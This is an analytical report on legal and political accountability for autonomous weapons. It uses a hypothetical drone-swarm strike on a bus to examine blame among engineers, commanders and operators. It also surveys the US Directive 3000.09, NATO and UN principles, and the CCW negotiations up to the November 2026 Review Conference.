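Dividing decisions among several people can cause serious trouble even when they all behave sensibly. An engineer might set the threshold at 0.85 because he expects an operator to check each target. An officer might choose a quorum of three because he believes the drones err independently. The operator might approve quickly because she assumes the engineer and the officer were cautious. Bo and colleagues write that users are entitled to assume that the people before them acted in good faith. Each person could therefore have a reasonable defence,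 although together they caused twelve deaths.

Lawyers disagree about whether one person, such as the commander, must make all the judgments that IHL requires or a chain of people can share them. If one commander is responsible, investigators know where to start, but he may have relied on settings that he couldn't check. If the duty is shared, it is harder to say who failed.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law has to change because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He is probably right about prosecutions, but he is less convincing when he suggests that the law barely addresses weapons under reduced human control,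 because a state is already responsible for its army's conduct under Article 4, whatever the operators intended.

Oktenli replies, in effect, that existing law is enough if states apply it earlier, when they choose the composition rule. When he summarizes the SIPRI study, he gives the fourth obstacle as the difficulty of foreseeing what the weapon will do, not the difficulty of investigating it. He treats only that obstacle as partly an engineering problem, but according to the study, engineering could help considerably with investigation.

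His proposal would make it easier to find out who chose the quorum and what that person knew. But a careless choice still wouldn't be a war crime, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz's objection about intent remains.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Oktenli wants this weapons review to cover the composition rule as well as the hardware.

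A good review could also help prosecutors. Its findings can go into the weapon's manual, and Bo and colleagues explain that using a weapon outside the authorised circumstances can be evidence of intent or knowledge. If the manual allows a quorum of three only on roads closed to civilians, a commander who sends the drones along a bus route would find it hard to claim he didn't know the danger.

In practice, reviews are a weak basis for holding states responsible. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* cites the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja's finding that states have implemented Article 36 poorly. Most have no review mechanism. The article does not bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States. States that do carry out reviews need not publish the results. If a state skips a review, another state is unlikely to bring a claim until someone is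 harmed.

The composition rule is also difficult to review because changing one setting can alter it. Experts broadly agree that a modification needs a new review if it changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects its legality, but they haven't settled how to recognise such a modification. Lowering the quorum from three to two should qualify. An army could avoid deciding whether a change needs a new review by asking the reviewer to approve any quorum from one to five, but that approval would allow a single drone to trigger an attack. Reviewers should approve particular settings and require the joint error rate for each.

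### Liability without a guilty individual

Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold the state responsible instead of an individual. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Malik and colleagues describe her proposal as an answer to the problem that an autonomous weapon can carry out an attack but cannot form criminal intent.

After the attack on the bus, the victims' families would have the real advantage of not needing to prove what the operator or commander was thinking. But if they still had to prove a violation of IHL, the state could again argue that a malfunction isn't a violation. States could remove that defence by agreeing to pay for every civilian whom their autonomous weapons kill by mistake. This would also give them a financial reason to test for shared errors, although a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of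 war. The families would also need a court or claims body, since the Articles on State Responsibility mainly provide for claims by one state against another.

Reed's proposal is broader. She uses "imputed accountability" to mean holding a person or institution accountable for an act they may not have committed themselves. She notes that in civilian life, companies and managers can already be liable for workplace accidents if they did not reasonably ensure compliance with safety rules.

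Reed does not specify who should answer for an attack like the one on the bus, or before which body. A court that convicted a commander without proof of fault would be doing what the *Blaškić* appeal judges refused to do. If the state had to pay instead, her proposal would look much like a war tort. She sees "vanishingly small prospects" of achieving accountability, and attributes the difficulty more to politics than to technology.

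Castellanos-Jankiewicz favours making companies liable, which could cover mistakes that began in the software. He complains that the latest UN experts' report assigns these companies no responsibility. To win, the families might need to see the target library and the test results, but the companies guard their commercial secrets. The company could also blame the army for choosing too low a quorum, and the army could blame the company for supplying a faulty library. One solution would be to let the families claim the full amount from either and leave the two to divide the cost.

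### Notifying a legislature within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a political check instead of a legal penalty. For offensive autonomous cyber weapons that could affect civilian infrastructure, a government would have to notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising deployment. The government would confirm that it had reviewed legal responsibility for the operation and whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. Committee members could question the reviewers in private, and the committee would publish a censored summary.

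A paper comparing oversight bodies in six democracies concludes that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and then only for covert action. The British committee generally cannot examine ongoing operations, and Australian law excludes particular operations altogether. The paper favors the Canadian model, in which a minister may block a harmful review during an operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. The legal classifications are the paper's own. Three runs of a language model produced the same count, which is only a modest check.

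For the drones, a notice would record what the government had authorised before anyone knew about the bus, so ministers could not later pretend they had approved a narrower area or a stricter quorum. But one notice might cover a month of missions, so it would reveal little about a particular attack. Requiring one for every mission could produce more notices than a committee could read.

The government could also avoid the duty if the duty applied only after an internal finding about who was responsible. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this and would attach the duty to the authorisation itself. Their plan is untested, even for cyber weapons. It would put pressure on ministers, who have far more power than an operator over the choice of weapon, but it would not compensate anyone or establish who was guilty.

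### Blame and the operator

After the attack on the bus, investigators will probably find the operator's name first, because her approval is signed and time-stamped. She may also have had the least power over what happened. Other people chose the threshold, the quorum and the target library, and decided how many drones she would supervise. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure in a system she barely controlled, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

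Criminal law gives the operator some protection, since an honest mistake is not a war crime under either treaty. She could still lose her career, face disciplinary charges or be named in the press. A force that wanted to protect its senior officers and suppliers would have a reason to keep a confirmation button even if operators had no time to use it properly.

Deveraux's framework could make this better or worse. Its foreword refers to holding operators accountable for the missions they authorise, and Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels. Moving that authority down the hierarchy may speed up an attack, but it also moves the blame towards people with less influence over the weapons' design. But he also wants set procedures for investigating unintended attacks, and a way to share the lessons with everyone involved in development, training and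 use. He suggests a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation. It could reveal that several operators had made the same mistake with the same screen, which would be evidence that the screen was at fault.

The person recorded as confirming an attack is sometimes the right one to hold responsible. If the operator had a clear picture of the bus, enough time and a real chance to refuse, she should answer for approving the attack. If her commander gave her 40 drones and punished every refusal, he should answer for much of it. If the software hid drone 4's low score, investigators should question whoever designed the screen and whoever accepted it for use.

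The approval form described earlier would not identify all these people, because it doesn't record who chose the quorum, the software version or the target library. The person who approves each setting should sign for it and attach the test results they saw. The officer who decides how many drones the operator will supervise should sign that decision too.

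## What do governments require?

Most published government rules require less than a signature from everyone who shaped the attack. The relevant questions for the five drones are whether each text requires a person to approve the launcher itself, whether it covers drones acting as a group, and whether it requires the force to keep records that lead back to a person.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association objects that the directive doesn't define an appropriate level. The vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons,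 kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The Research Service adds that human judgment means people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. An officer who permits attacks on any launcher along the road before noon has made those decisions, so area authorisation can meet the standard. The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for further input.

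Approval of each target is therefore optional, but it can spare developers a senior review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this review. But it loses the exemption if it also has a mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. So the five drones need the review if they have a mode in which three passing scores start an attack, even if their commander never turns that mode on.

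The directive also exempts some weapons that do choose their own targets. This exemption covers only weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships under an operator's supervision, and that target objects, such as incoming missiles, not people.

This US test depends on what the designers intended, whereas the chair of the UN expert group said that only a weapon's capability counts. A drone that could attack by itself after someone changed an obscure setting might therefore be semi-autonomous under the US test but autonomous by the chair's standard.

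The directive is less clear about groups because it does not apply to unarmed platforms. Drones 1, 2 and 3 carry no warheads. If reviewers assess each drone separately, the directive covers neither the drone that found the launcher nor the one that gave its track number to the bus. If they treat all five as one weapon system, they have to assess the unarmed drones and the composition rule too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which it says would require a new definition.

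A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved and the change takes it outside the scope of their approval. An army might not count lowering the quorum from three drones to two as a substantial change, although doing so made a wrongful attack about twenty times as likely in the earlier example with independent errors.

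One of the directive's five AI principles is "traceable", which has a narrower meaning there than in this report. It requires staff to understand how the department develops and operates its AI, and to be able to audit the methods, data sources and design documents. After the attack on the bus, an auditor could use those documents to look for a mislabelled picture in the target library, but the documents wouldn't necessarily show who approved the attack or what she saw on her screen. The directive also calls for standards on collecting data once a weapon is in service. These could include a log of approvals, but the directive's policy section doesn't require one. An investigator could probably identify the officials who approved the weapon more easily than the person who approved the strike.

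### Changes under way in Washington

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the military to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the directive's 2023 wording may be out of date.

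Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Congress should at least learn of any change, because the law requires the secretary to explain it to the defence committees within 30 days.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an "urgent military need", but the duty to allow for human judgment still applies. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the department must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. The notice can have a classified annex, so the public might not find out which weapon it covers. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

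American targeting doctrine may be moving further from human confirmation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision predicts a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the road example, this would replace the operator's approval with, at most, a veto. The revision also says that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems, but that relying only on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

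A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. But "critical operational decisions" could mean the decision to attack a particular launcher or the decision to send out the drones.

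Congress might write some of the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June, that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would involve. The bill would, however, require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. That could help the bus passengers' families more than another reference to judgment, because the Pentagon would have to tell somebody outside the department about the strike.

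### Principles that other states share

The United States has promoted similar language abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023. The Congressional Research Service reports that 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021, and Britain published a policy on AI in defence in 2022. Much of this language resembles the eleven Guiding Principles that parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted in 2019. None of the four texts creates new duties under international law.

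| Text | Must a person approve each target? | Does it have rules for groups? | Must records lead back to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles (2019) | No, but humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons | No | No, but a "responsible chain of human command and control" must exist |
| NATO principles (2021) | No, but "clear human responsibility" must apply | No | No. "Traceability" concerns the review of methods, sources and procedures |
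| British policy (2022) | No, but "context-appropriate human involvement" is required | No | No log of approvals is specified |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No, but staff should take "appropriate care" | No | No. Staff should be able to audit design documents and data sources |

The British policy is unusually open about what human involvement can mean. A person may supervise the weapon as it operates, or may only set its limits beforehand. An officer who chose the road, the hours and the class of target could therefore satisfy the policy without seeing any vehicle. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, adds senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the organisation. Investigators therefore have someone to question about the software, but not about a particular strike.

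The Guiding Principles also rule out passing accountability to machines, but that doesn't help determine whether the operator, her commander or the person who set the quorum is accountable.

### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

These four states have published much less about their own rules, so most of what is known comes from their diplomacy. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its description includes weapons that nobody can stop once they are active and that keep learning until they exceed human expectations. A ban that narrow would affect few weapons that anyone is likely to build. It would probably allow the five drones, since the operator can cancel an attack and the software doesn't learn during the mission.

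Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. It could therefore argue that whoever sent the drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia exercised control, even if software chose the propane tank. Israel has also argued that existing law is sufficient.

Ukraine officially denies that it fields weapons that attack without human involvement. This is hard to reconcile with The Cipher Brief's account of the Octopus interceptor, unless Kyiv counts the launch as involvement. Ukraine has been more open to new law than Russia. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua and citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

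### The UN expert group's text

Such a protocol would belong to the CCW, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and in its last three years worked on "elements" that could form the basis of an instrument. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was one of the main points of dispute at the September 2025 session.

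The experts' drafts deal with groups of weapons better than the American directive does. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Like the "operating together" proposal mentioned earlier, this definition would probably cover the five drones as one weapon, but not ten drones that merely fly over the same field.

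The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reviews the July 2026 draft, which contains fuller requirements. Paragraph 32 of the draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Paragraph 36 would require human judgement and control, and lists practical measures for achieving them. The draft also calls for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

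If the five drones count as one weapon, engineers should test them together, which could reveal shared errors. The draft doesn't appear to state this explicitly, so a state could still argue that five reliable drones make a reliable group.

The draft regulates weapons that can engage targets without human intervention, so the control it requires can't depend on human confirmation of every target.

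Paragraph 39(c) would require the weapon's operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This comes closer to requiring useful records than the American principle does, because it covers how the weapon operates as well as how people built it. A force could still comply with a log that shows every score and message but not who chose the quorum. The experts' separate principle that humans keep responsibility doesn't solve this problem unless it comes with a duty to record the decisions those humans make.

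The ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which they wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. Its rule would prohibit sending autonomous weapons to hunt for buses, even ones that soldiers were using.

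A missile launcher is military by nature, so the drones on the road would still be lawful. The rule limits what people may tell the drones to look for, but it doesn't prevent the software from mistaking a bus for a launcher.

The ICRC wrote before the group's final session, where delegates could still change the draft. Anews reports that the group reached consensus on a set of elements in September but did not decide whether they should be legally binding.

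### The Review Conference of November 2026

That question went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the experts' text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, 66 of them parties to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

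Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) puts support for the idea at nearly 100 of the 128 parties. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. LB.ua reports that Russia also dragged out the talks.

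Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explains that the parties settled on "develop" instead. Under the new mandate, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and can recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

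Both descriptions are fair. The group has moved from listing elements to preparing an instrument, but the mandate places no new restriction on the five drones, and the states that opposed binding rules can block them again in 2028.

### Binding rules or existing law?

The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in an October 2026 resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. That is far more states than supported binding rules in Geneva, partly because every UN member can vote in the committee, including many that are not CCW parties. The resolution can't force anyone to negotiate, but it shows that the opponents are a small minority.

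Supporters of a treaty argue that the general law of war leaves too much unsettled. It forbids attacks on civilians but does not specifically ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it does not require a log of each attack. Supporters also want limits in place before armies depend on these weapons. The UN human rights office adds that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

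The United States defends existing law partly on humanitarian grounds. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. A rule that always required human approval could then lead to more deaths, for instance if a drone had better information than its operator. This is a reasonable objection to a badly written treaty, but not to requiring joint tests or reliable logs, which would help establish whether the weapons are more accurate.

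American officials have also said that they may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if their competitors do. A treaty that rivals ignored would disadvantage the states that obeyed it, and as Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged, inspectors can't reliably prove that a drone has no autonomous mode. But the same argument gives every competitor a reason to go ahead, so it supports an agreement that includes the rivals at least as well as it supports having no agreement.

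Those who rely on existing law can fairly say that it already binds every state, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. A treaty can also be vague. One that required only "appropriate" human judgment would allow area authorisation on the road as much as the American directive does.

The directive shows the weakness of leaving the details to national policy. American officers have to follow it, but other countries can't enforce it, and a president ordered a new version within 90 days. A treaty would be much harder to change quietly, and other parties could complain if a state broke it.

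States that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate in a forum where no single government has a veto. They did this for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could have stronger wording, but would probably not bind the states with the most advanced groups of drones.
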